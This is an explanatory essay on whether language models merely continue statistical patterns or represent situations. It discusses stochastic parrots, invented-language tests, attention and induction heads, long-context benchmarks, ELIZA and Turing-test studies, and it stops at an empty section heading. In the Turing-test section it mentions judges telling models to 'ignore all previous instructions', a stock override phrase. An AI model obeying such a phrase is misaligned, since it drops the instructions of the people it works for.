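The best-known name for a model that continues patterns in its training text is "stochastic parrot", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random, and "parrot" refers to repeating speech without understanding it.

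Bender, Gebru and colleagues distinguish transformers from n-gram models, though people often use the phrase as if it meant an n-gram model. They note that n-gram models usually use five preceding words or fewer, whereas transformers use much longer stretches of text and can write text that seems coherent over several paragraphs. Their example is GPT-3 answering a series of questions about a Russian mercenary group, on topic and in a consistent format.

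They write "seems" because they think the coherence comes largely from the reader. People understand one another by working out what a speaker believes and intends. They do the same, without noticing, when they read a stranger's text, even if a machine produced it. Lake and Murphy likewise point out that readers fill the gaps in a model's output from their own knowledge. A reader's impression of coherence is therefore a poor measure of what a system represents.

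Bender, Gebru and colleagues go further. They hold that a language model generates text with no intention to communicate and no representation of the world or of what the reader is thinking, because it never exchanges thoughts with anyone during training and has no means of doing so. This argument supports the claim about intent much better than the stronger claim about representation, though the two are easy to confuse. A network could have no intention to communicate and still keep a record of where Mara put the key, if the record helps it predict the next word. The contents of the training data don't settle whether it keeps one.

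The linguist Emily Bender still holds the strong view. According to *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, a report in the student newspaper The Student Life, she told a lecture audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared a model to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives one of a fixed set of answers whatever the question. Taken literally, the comparison is wrong even for infini-gram, which picks the right token from tens of thousands almost half the time. She may have meant that nothing in the process is directed at truth, so correct and false answers arise in the same way. That is a serious objection to relying on a model's answers, but it doesn't settle what the process represents.

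*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes at least seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot", including claims about reasoning, goals and social accountability. The one that bears on n-gram models is the "Markovian" claim that a language model is only a chain of statistical transitions between tokens. According to the essay, this claim fairly describes the models of 2010 but has been refuted for transformers, which learn internal representations.

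In mathematics, a Markov chain is any process whose next step depends only on its current state. A transformer with a fixed context window meets this definition if the whole window counts as the state, but it differs from an n-gram model in how it gets its probabilities. An n-gram model reads them from a table of past occurrences, so it has none for a sequence that never occurred, while a transformer computes them for any sequence. Calling a transformer "Markovian" doesn't settle whether that computation involves a record of the scene.

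### Writing in a language that has no training text

One way to test the counting view is to ask a model for text whose correct form is improbable by any count. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models in plain English and gave no examples of correct output. They were challenging what they call the strong version of the stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that statistics of which tokens occur together, surface patterns of syntax and similar regularities can explain everything a model does.

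They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama (a base model), Qwen with its "thinking" mode on, and Qwen with it off. In thinking mode, Qwen writes out intermediate steps before answering. Each of the five produced 50 separate outputs for each rule.

The first group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw". In one condition, the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In another, it presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that merely repeats what is in its prompt should use the rare pairs about equally often in both conditions, but GPT-4o, OLMo and Qwen with thinking used them far more in the second. In GPT-4o's typical story, rare pairs rose from 0.2% of all letter pairs to 57%. For OLMo the figures were 0.6% and 71%, and for Qwen with thinking 2% and 63%, after the researchers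 had removed material such as repeated prompts from the outputs. Llama hardly used the pairs in either condition, and the difference was too small to be reliable.

In the second group, models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". One version of the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first. Nearby verbs in English usually have related meanings, so this requirement goes against a strong pattern. All five models chose less similar pairs of verbs under this version, but they also marked fewer verbs correctly.

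The third group is the most informative because its tasks had answer keys. In one task, models translated between two invented systems that use the same tense endings with different meanings. In the first system, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that kept "-qw" unchanged would turn the past into the future. The task combined about 15 such requirements. Another translation task combined about 17, and its answers had to consist mostly of digits and punctuation marks and share no characters with the prompt.

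On the first of these tasks, all five models came closer to the answer key than random strings did. This is easy to do, since a model could beat a random string by copying the endings from the prompt into the wrong places. Copying can't help with the second task, and the models' scores on it differed widely. On a scale of similarity to the answer key from 0 to 1, the median was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama, which showed no detectable sign of having followed the rules. Qwen with thinking sometimes matched an answer key exactly.

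Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether the answers could have come from training text. They searched eight large collections for 19 strings from their tasks and found only one of the strings, which appeared a few times in unrelated contexts. They then gave the translation prompts to infini-gram, which predicts tokens from counts over trillions of tokens of text. Only one of the 12 versions led it to predict a token from the answer, and that token was out of order. Infini-gram therefore fails at a task that at least one neural network can sometimes do.

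This is good evidence against the strong hypothesis as Zimmerman and colleagues define it, because exact translations into a language with no speakers and no texts are very hard to explain by the frequencies of token sequences. They call the result an existence proof that some models sometimes do more than use surface patterns, and say explicitly that it is not evidence of human-equivalent understanding. They examined only outputs, so they can't say what form the abstraction takes inside the network.

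Two features of the study limit what it shows about models in general. Llama, the closest of the five to a pure text predictor, gave the weakest results, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of model that the parrot argument was originally about. Qwen succeeded on the hardest task with its thinking mode but did far worse without it. Working through 17 rules one at a time in ordinary English may turn a very improbable answer into a series of fairly probable steps. If so, the model could reread part of what it needed to keep track of in the text it had just written.

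The study is also more about following instructions than keeping track of scenes. A model that applies a rule about tense is using the prompt's content, so it has some semantic representation in the weak sense, at least of the rule. The same model could still lose track of a key that moves twice in a story.

### How abstract may a pattern be?

Someone who believes that models only continue patterns could accept all these results. Translating according to stated rules is also a pattern, and the training text contains plenty of examples of people following instructions. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that if patterns can have any level of abstraction, essentially everything in their paper counts as pattern matching. By that standard, everything a person does with language does too, so the claim that models only continue patterns no longer rules anything out.

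A pattern-continuer writes what usually follows similar text, but two texts can be similar in many ways. They may share their last four tokens, have words of the same categories in the same places, or describe the same kind of scene, such as someone opening a box. At the most abstract level, both may describe somebody putting an object somewhere and somebody else later looking for it. In such texts, the object usually turns up where it was last put. But a system can't apply this pattern to Mara's story without establishing where she last put the key. Continuing a pattern this abstract involves keeping a record of the situation, so at this level the supposed alternatives, continuing patterns and tracking the situation, become one hypothesis.

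To test the claim, we have to specify in advance which similarities count. A reasonable version is that the ending depends on nearby phrases, the categories of the words and the type of scene, but not on which facts the story has established. If so, a model that only continues patterns should treat the endings of two stories alike when the stories differ only in those facts.

Consider a second version of Mara's story with "box" and "drawer" exchanged in the first two steps. She puts the key in the drawer, later moves it to the box, and then gives the box to Tom. Both versions contain the same words, the same type of scene and the same last sentence, but Tom should now find a key. The quantity to measure is the difference

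D = P("nothing" | key moved out of the box) − P("nothing" | key moved into the box)

A 3-gram model has a D of zero, because it uses only the last two tokens, which are the same in both versions. So does any system that responds only to the type of scene, however sophisticated its way of classifying scenes. If a model gives "nothing" a probability of 0.7 in the first version and 0.2 in the second, D is 0.5, and this form of pattern continuation doesn't explain the model's predictions for that story.

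A defender can then propose a cleverer pattern, for instance that the thing named after "moves it to" is the one with something in it. This gets both versions right without a record of the key, but another story can test it. If Mara moves the key to the drawer and then moves a coin from the drawer to a jar, the rule picks the jar, even if the question is about the key. Further changes could move the key back again, put other events in between, or describe the move without the word "moves" ("she thought the drawer would be safer"). The same stories could test the category rules suggested in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, once someone states those rules precisely enough to make predictions. Each change rules out some patterns but leaves more abstract ones possible. A model that still answers correctly after many changes may be following a very general pattern, that things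 stay where people last put them, but to follow it the model has to work out from the story where that was.

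## What does attention over a long context contribute?

When Tom opens the box, a 3-gram model can use only the previous two tokens to predict the next one. A transformer can use every token in its context window through attention, the operation around which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built the first transformer in 2017. Earlier neural language models mostly stored the preceding text in a single list of numbers that they updated at every word, so information from the sentence about the drawer could be lost in any later update. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) gives rough figures for how much context each kind of model could use: 10 to 20 tokens for counting models in commercial software, about 200 for earlier neural networks, and up to a thousand for the transformers of the time.

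### Queries, keys and values

Inside a transformer, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that the network revises layer by layer. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three tables of numbers learned in training to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token. The better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it passes on to the current token.

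For all tokens at once, the calculation is

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. A language model also sets the weights of later tokens to zero, since it has to predict those tokens.

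In this example, the text is "Mara locked the drawer. She", and the query for "She" is (1, 2, 0, 1). All the vectors are invented, and √d is 2. To keep the sum short, the example uses only three earlier tokens and leaves out "She" itself, which a real model would include.

| Earlier token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
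| locked | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 2) |
| drawer | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 3) |

The result is 0.67 × (4, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 3), or about (2.9, 0.9). After one more multiplication, the network adds this to the vector for "She", which now contains information mostly from "Mara". Without the division by √d, the weight of "Mara" would rise from 0.67 to 0.87. Real queries and keys often have a hundred numbers or more, so their dot products can be much larger. Without the division, the softmax would then give nearly all the weight to one token, and training would have trouble adjusting the others.

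One set of these three tables makes up an attention head. Large models have dozens of layers with dozens of heads each, and later layers work on vectors that earlier ones have changed. The vector at "drawer" may therefore come to contain more than the word, perhaps the fact that Mara's key is there, but the formula does not guarantee this. The formula also does not account for word order, so the network has to get information about positions in some other way. Otherwise, a single layer of attention would give a full stop the same result after "from the box to the drawer" as after "from the drawer to the box".

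Attention is similar to search, so *UNREAL* (2026) tests it as a search method. The paper splits a long text into chunks, averages the keys in each chunk and the queries in a question, and ranks the chunks by the dot product of their average key with the average query. The model that supplies these vectors was not trained for this kind of search.

### Why names, topic and style stay steady

Lake and Murphy thought that GPT-3 wrote coherently because it could take in much more context, and the formula shows how that would help. Once "Mara" has appeared, its key and value remain available while it stays in the window. When a later sentence needs a name, a head can give that token a large weight and make "Mara" more probable than thousands of other names. If the first page mentions nets, tides and a harbour, every later prediction can draw a little from all of them, so the story is likely to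 stay on the coast. The past tense and short sentences can carry over in the same way, and none of this requires the model to work out what has happened in the story.

Access to earlier text doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. Lake and Murphy noticed that GPT-3 sometimes followed a string of associations far from the original topic.

### Induction heads

Researchers understand one way of using earlier text particularly well. An induction head continues a sequence of the form A B … A with B. Suppose a story introduces "Mara Quennell", a name that appears nowhere in the training text, and two pages later the model has just written "Mara" again. It takes two heads in different layers to produce the surname:

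1. A head in an early layer adds to each token's vector some information about the token before it. The vector for "Quennell" now includes the fact that "Mara" came before it. (The example treats "Quennell" as one token.)
2. In a later layer, the query from the new "Mara" matches the key that the network computes from that vector. The induction head gives "Quennell" a large weight and makes it more probable as the next token.

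One layer couldn't do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A share no information at the start. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads appear during a short phase of training, just as the model gets much better at learning from examples in its context.

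To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens twice. Statistics learned from the training text don't help with random tokens, so the model can predict the second half only by copying from the first. With this test, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, using sequences of 128 tokens. Models with an extra copying component developed only four induction heads but copied better. Much of what induction heads do therefore seems to be plain copying, which a separate component can take over.

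Neither of Lake and Murphy's explanations of a coherent story covers this kind of copying. It doesn't depend on what usually followed similar beginnings in training, since it works for a name that never appeared there. It also needs no representation of the situation, because it uses only the wording of the present text. It can keep Mara's surname the same throughout the context window but still get her story wrong. If the story began "In the box lay a key" and Tom's scene reads "In the box lay", an induction head raises the probability of "a" and then "key", although the key is now in the drawer.

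Other parts of the network seem to control when these heads copy. In *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), the induction heads of Llama-2-7b attended strongly to an earlier item when the sentence required repeating it, but not in a control sentence. Some mechanism in the network must distinguish the two cases, though it could be fairly simple.

### Can a head copy a meaning?

Induction heads copy tokens, but translating a word requires carrying over its meaning without its spelling. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that appear to do this and called them concept induction heads. They found them by looking for heads that copy a whole word at once. For example, the bird name "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head's output makes "ax" more probable before the model has written "w", the head probably carries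 the whole word. The heads that did this most strongly tended to attend to the last token of a word, where other research suggests that networks gather the word's meaning.

The researchers then disabled each kind of head in turn, replacing its output with its average output on unrelated text. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate lists of words. Without the concept heads, it copied nonsense normally but did worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms. Two other models behaved similarly, and the results for a fourth were less clear. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence by Nabokov that it was supposed to copy. It dropped "not without pleasure" and moved several phrases, but still had the narrator rereading his comments and borrowing light from the poet.

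In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while the model was translating the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The heads evidently carried a meaning that the model could express in more than one language.

The same group followed this up in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025). They used the concept heads' learned weights to extract part of each word's vector, then calculated sums such as Athens − Greece + China, which should be nearest to Beijing. The right word was nearest 80% of the time, compared with 47% when they used the full vectors. Unlike the entries in a table of counts, these vectors reflect how words are related in meaning, so a model can continue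 a pattern even when no sequence of tokens in its training text matches it exactly.

An attention head that copies the meaning of "key" doesn't record where the key is. Most of these experiments concern single words and names, and a model could represent the meanings of "key", "box" and "drawer" well without representing the fact that Mara moved the key from the box to the drawer. The Nabokov paraphrase is better evidence that a model represents such facts, because the model also preserved the relations between the words. But the original sentence appeared twice in its context, so the model could have paraphrased it one phrase at a time.

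### The technician's pronoun

Choosing a pronoun tests whether a model connects a fact with the right person. In an example from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a technician thinks "they" have been having a bad day, and a customer feels energetic because "she" has slept deeply. The model then has to choose a pronoun for the technician, who has completed the repair. People almost never get this wrong, but earlier research found that adding one sentence about another person reduced models' accuracy by 34%.

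Trinley and colleagues considered three ways a model might choose a pronoun. It might connect the technician with "they", which is the right method and a small piece of a situation model. It might instead repeat the latest pronoun, "she", or follow the stereotype that technicians are men and write "he". They found internal states corresponding to each method in all six of the models they examined most closely, and transplanting such a state from one story into another could change the pronoun. They then combined the three methods into a simple formula that very closely matched the probabilities ten models gave to the pronouns. For most models, the formula became less accurate when they removed both the latest pronoun and the stereotype, but removing the connection with the person made little difference.

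This last comparison separates the methods better in some models than in others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the formula's agreement with the model (on a scale where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.915 to 0.700 when the formula used only the connection with the person. For the largest OLMo model, it fell only from 0.991 to 0.980, so the formula gives little evidence of which method that model used.

When Trinley and colleagues switched off 29 concept-copying heads in Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy fell from 88% to 30%. On stories designed to reveal copying of single tokens, switching off one token-copying head raised its accuracy from 46% to 90%. The test used only 50 examples, but it suggests that the model had the information it needed and that token copying interfered with its use. When a story uses the same pronoun for everyone, copying that pronoun produces the same text as correctly tracking each character's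 pronoun.

### What do models take from distant text?

LAMBADA, a test that Denis Paperno and colleagues published in 2016, consists of passages from novels with the last word missing. People could guess the word after reading the whole passage, but not from the last sentence alone. In 2019, OpenAI reported that GPT-2 got 63% right. GPT-3 got 76% in 2020, or 86% when its prompt included a few solved examples. A counting model with a short context would do poorly on this test, so the scores show that these models used the wider passage. They show less about how the models used it, because in most of the passages the missing word has already appeared, often as a character's name, and could often be copied.

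O'Connor and Andreas measured which features of distant text help prediction at all. They trained small models with GPT-2's design on Wikipedia articles. One model had an extra 512 tokens of earlier text, another did without them, and the rest had them in some damaged form. The loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions, and the share of useful information that the damage destroyed is

(loss with damaged text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the text − loss with intact text)

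If the three losses were 4.12, 4.10 and 4.20 (invented figures), the damage would have destroyed 0.02 / 0.10, or 20%. The researchers measured this separately for the first 256 tokens after the damaged text and for the next 256.

| Damage to the distant text | Lost for the first 256 tokens | Lost for the next 256 |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Groups of three words shuffled throughout | 31% | 50% |
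| Words shuffled within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Sentences shuffled but intact inside | 17% | 14% |
| Only names and quantities kept | 39% | 31% |
| Replaced by still earlier text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

Distant text evidently does more than indicate the topic, since earlier text on the same topic was a poor substitute. It also does more than supply names. But keeping only the nouns and verbs among the nearer tokens reduced their contribution by just 13%, and keeping only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) among the farther tokens slightly improved predictions. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that predictions improved because the models had less detail to memorise and so overfitted less.

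They conclude that long contexts matter, "but not their detailed syntactic and propositional content". If true, this would help Lake and Murphy's case, because the propositional content is what a story says. The figures don't fully support the conclusion. Shuffling the words within each sentence removed 55% of the information for the farther tokens, so something about their order mattered. Content words in their original order also preserve much of who did what. For example, "Mara moved key box drawer" is still fairly clear.

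The results also come from small 2021 models and are averages over all tokens in Wikipedia articles. Increasing the context from 256 to 768 tokens improved perplexity, a standard measure of prediction, by only about 4%. A model might need word order to predict just one word in a thousand, such as the word for what Tom finds, and this would hardly affect the average.

### Finding one fact in a long text

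In a different kind of test, a model must answer a question about one sentence, the "needle", placed in a long irrelevant text, the "haystack". In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Models did best when that document was at the beginning or end of the set, and GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse with it in the middle than with no documents at all.

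One reason longer texts are harder may be that the softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so every irrelevant token takes a little of the total. Suppose the important token has a score of 8 and all the others have 0. Among 1,000 others, its weight is e⁸ / (e⁸ + 1,000), or about 0.75. Among 100,000 others, its weight is only 0.03, and its score would have to rise to about 12.6 to restore the weight of 0.75. A model can learn to produce such high scores, presumably more easily when the question repeats words from the needle.

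*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find a relevant sentence, the "needle", in a long text when it shares no important words with the question. One needle says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o got 99% right with short texts but 70% with 32,000 tokens, and at that length most of the other models scored less than half of what they had on short texts. The task became easy again when the question shared words with the needle. High scores on older needle tests had therefore come partly from matching words, which is a shortcut if the test is meant to measure understanding.

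Small models still do poorly at this. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. The paper's method uses the question to adjust how a token's position affects attention, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%. The original score therefore understated how many of these questions the model could answer when attention favoured the right sentence. *UNREAL* found that passages resembling the question interfere more than random ones, as one would expect if tokens compete for attention.

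It isn't settled how much of models' trouble with long contexts comes from finding the relevant sentence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) lengthens NoLiMa's texts to as much as a million characters and requires models to cite that sentence as evidence. Its title nearly contradicts that of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), but both papers could be right about different tasks.

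Frontier models have improved a great deal, though unevenly. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the response to a particular one, such as the fourth poem about tapirs. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) surveyed scores for the eight-request version. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on conversations of between half a million and a million tokens. All three models could take in a million tokens, so the size of a model's window is a poor guide to how well the model uses it.

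Another test, GraphWalks, fills the window with a list of links between points in a network. One version asks for all the points that link directly to a given point, and the other asks for the points reached by following links for several steps. The score drops for both wrong points and missing ones. Agentpedia, an online guide, relays results that Anthropic published in June 2026. With a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on direct links and 79.4 on several steps, down from 91.1 on several steps with 256,000 tokens. The model found single facts in a very long text almost perfectly but was less accurate at combining them. Following Mara's key through a story also takes several steps, though over far fewer tokens.

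### Summaries of 150 novels

A summary of a novel has to draw on the whole book. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to summarise 150 novels, averaging about 147,000 tokens each, and compared the results with Wikipedia's plot summaries. The "attention" in the title mostly means which chapters a summary covers. To measure it, they had another model match each sentence of a summary to the chapters it described. The matching is itself difficult, and that model scored 80 out of 100 against matches made by people.

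Wikipedia's summaries cover the chapters fairly evenly, with a slight preference for the second half. Most models favoured the endings more strongly, and did so more when they had the full text than when they had only the title and author and relied on their training. This suggests that the long context is the cause, since a general habit of writing about endings should appear in both cases. The prompts placed the request for a summary after the novel, so the last chapters were the closest to it. Still, an emphasis on endings isn't necessarily a failure of comprehension, as many readers share it. The full text did improve coverage, with models leaving out 27% of chapters on average, compared with 42% without it. Wikipedia's summaries left out 22% and GPT 5.4's left out 17%.

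Hicke and colleagues measured actual attention weights only in Qwen 3.5 9B, and only for four of the novels. While the model wrote each sentence of its summary, they recorded how much weight it gave each chapter. In 63% of cases, the sentence described the chapter that received the most weight. For *Carmilla*, a short novel, the figure was 86% or 95%, depending on the prompt. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, it was 25% or 33%, still better than chance.

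Attention to the right chapter must help, but it doesn't show what the model took from the chapter. A model could attend to the right page and still get a character's fate backwards. O'Connor and Andreas also cite evidence that attention weights don't always correspond to what determines a model's predictions. Asking a model questions about whole novels, or checking the long stories it writes for contradictions, can test more directly what it took from the text.

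### Access to the text and a record of the situation

Mara's story is short enough to avoid these difficulties with length. When Tom opens the box, the model can attend to every earlier sentence, including the one where the key goes into the box and the one where it moves to the drawer. If an attention head gave both sentences equal weight, its output would average the two locations. Some part of the network has to use the order of the sentences so that the later location replaces the earlier one.

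The model could work out where the key is when Tom opens the box, by looking back at both sentences and determining which one still holds. People do something similar when they check an earlier page, and a system that can always look back has less need to remember. Or the model could work this out as it processes the second sentence and store the key's new place in the vectors there, so that later tokens only have to retrieve it. The second method is closer to the situation models that Zwaan and Radvansky describe, which readers update as they read. But the first method also produces an internal state that carries the key's place and affects the next word, even if that state lasts for only one word. That would be enough for a semantic representation in the weak sense, although copying "key" from the first sentence would not be.

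A model that can write notes may also keep part of its record of a long task in those notes, which attention can retrieve like any other text. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes.

A model with attention could use any of these methods, whatever the length of its context window. Researchers have found circuits in some models that look up an object's location or a character's belief, but they had to experiment on the networks themselves to find them. With a window of a million tokens, a model could retrieve the sentence about the drawer after six novels' worth of other text, and it might still write that Tom found a key.

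## Why does good conversation seem to show understanding, and what does it leave untested?

A language model has to keep a story going by itself, but in a conversation, a person does much to keep it going. The person usually chooses the topic, overlooks remarks that make no sense, and asks again when a reply is vague. If the model writes "that must have been hard for you", the person knows what "that" refers to. So a whole transcript can make sense even if only the person knew what it was about.

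### How ELIZA kept people talking

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program called ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions. The program swaps pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you". Then it looks for a keyword, fits the sentence to a pattern and copies part of the sentence into a reply. In these three rules, slightly simplified, X stands for whatever the person typed in that place:

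| Pattern after the swap | Reply |
|---|---|
| your (family member) X | Who else in your family X? |
| I X you | Why do you think I X you? |
| no keyword | Please go on. |

Suppose someone types "My mother lost the key". ELIZA changes "my" to "your", matches "mother" to a list of family words, and copies "lost the key" into a template. It can then reply, "Who else in your family lost the key?" If the person had typed "My mother glorped the key", the same steps would produce "Who else in your family glorped the key?"

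ELIZA could also store a phrase that followed "my" and bring it back when a later sentence contained no keyword. In a conversation Weizenbaum published, a woman types early on that "my boyfriend made me come here". Later, after talking about her father, she types only "Bullies". ELIZA had no rule for that word, so it retrieved the stored phrase and asked whether this had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The reader connects the two men, which makes the question look like one from a perceptive therapist.

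Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because patients expect a therapist to say little about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking and knows what a boat is. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room soon after she began typing to it.

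Lake and Murphy's point about readers filling gaps applies even to a list of words. An older language model placed "sculptor", "Acropolis" and "Parthenon" near "statue". A reader shown only those three words can work out that the missing word has something to do with Greek art, because the reader knows that the Parthenon is a temple and that temples contain statues. The model provided only the list. Lake and Murphy contrast fluent chat programs with systems that book flights. A booking system answers in canned phrases and nobody would mistake it for a person, but it turns a request for a morning flight from New York to Miami into a record that determines which ticket it sells. That record is a semantic representation in the weak sense.

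### From fluent speech to thought

After a Google engineer claimed that the company's conversational model LaMDA had a sense of self, the language researchers Kyle Mahowald and Anna Ivanova explained the mistake in a 2022 essay for The Conversation, *Google's powerful AI spotlights a human cognitive glitch*. They argue, much as Bender and Gebru had, that people automatically credit a speaker with goals, feelings and beliefs, even if the speaker is a program. They add that this habit harms people, because listeners often judge those with a foreign accent or a stutter to be less intelligent.

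Given the prompt "Peanut butter and pineapples", GPT-3 praised the combination as if it had tasted it. When asked why peanut butter and feathers taste great together, it wrote that both have a nutty flavour and that the peanut butter helps to offset the feather's texture. This answer is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it seems, because the prompt had already stated that the combination tastes great, and a person who had to finish the sentence might also write nonsense to suit it. Asking whether feathers belong in a sandwich would have been a fairer test.

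Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, call the inference the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. They distinguish two abilities:

- Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine.
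- Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, general knowledge, social understanding and a grasp of the situation under discussion.

Keeping track of Mara's key is part of functional competence. ELIZA had little formal or functional competence, since it reused most of its grammar from what the person typed.

The distinction comes from research on the brain. Certain areas respond when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess, calculate and handle complicated social situations. This is strong evidence that people can think without much language. But the fallacy concerns the reverse case, fluent language without thought, and aphasia provides only indirect evidence about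 that. A transformer also doesn't have to separate language from thought as a brain does. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) also objects that separate mechanisms in the brain don't imply that language and thought develop separately.

The distinction between formal and functional competence is still useful for choosing tests, whether or not the brain separates the two. Mahowald and colleagues judged that models up to GPT-4 had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. That judgment is out of date, because models' functional competence has since improved a great deal. But a grammatical reply is still mainly a test of formal competence.

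### What do judges look for in a Turing test?

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had judges exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decide which was the person. In the main experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants played 1,023 games of up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Some models received only basic instructions and background information. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to write like a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a third experiment, games lasted 15 minutes and had a median of 22 messages. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the person.

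| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

A machine passes if judges can't identify the person more often than they would by guessing, so all three models passed when they had the persona prompt. ELIZA's low scores show that the judges weren't just guessing.

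Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by citing the style of the writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried either. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

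The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate by specifying how to behave, without changing the network, so the difference between failing and passing was largely one of manner. GPT-4o can answer questions about a passage and ELIZA can't, yet the two did about equally well. The pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a system represents. Jones and Bergen respond to the objection that models pass through superficial tricks by arguing that a model has to seem more human than an actual person, which such tricks alone can't achieve. That supports a claim about how well models imitate people, but a model only has to do well on whatever the judges look at, and few of them looked at whether a reply depended on an earlier fact. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

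A later version uses judges who know the person being imitated. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that researcher's messages. In rounds of up to ten minutes, friends and colleagues picked the system over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. Each round had a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, partly to prevent questions about shared history, like what the judge had given the researcher for a birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues thought such questions would make the game trivial, but they would also have tested whether the system knew facts that it couldn't replace with a polite reply.

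### A problem told in pieces

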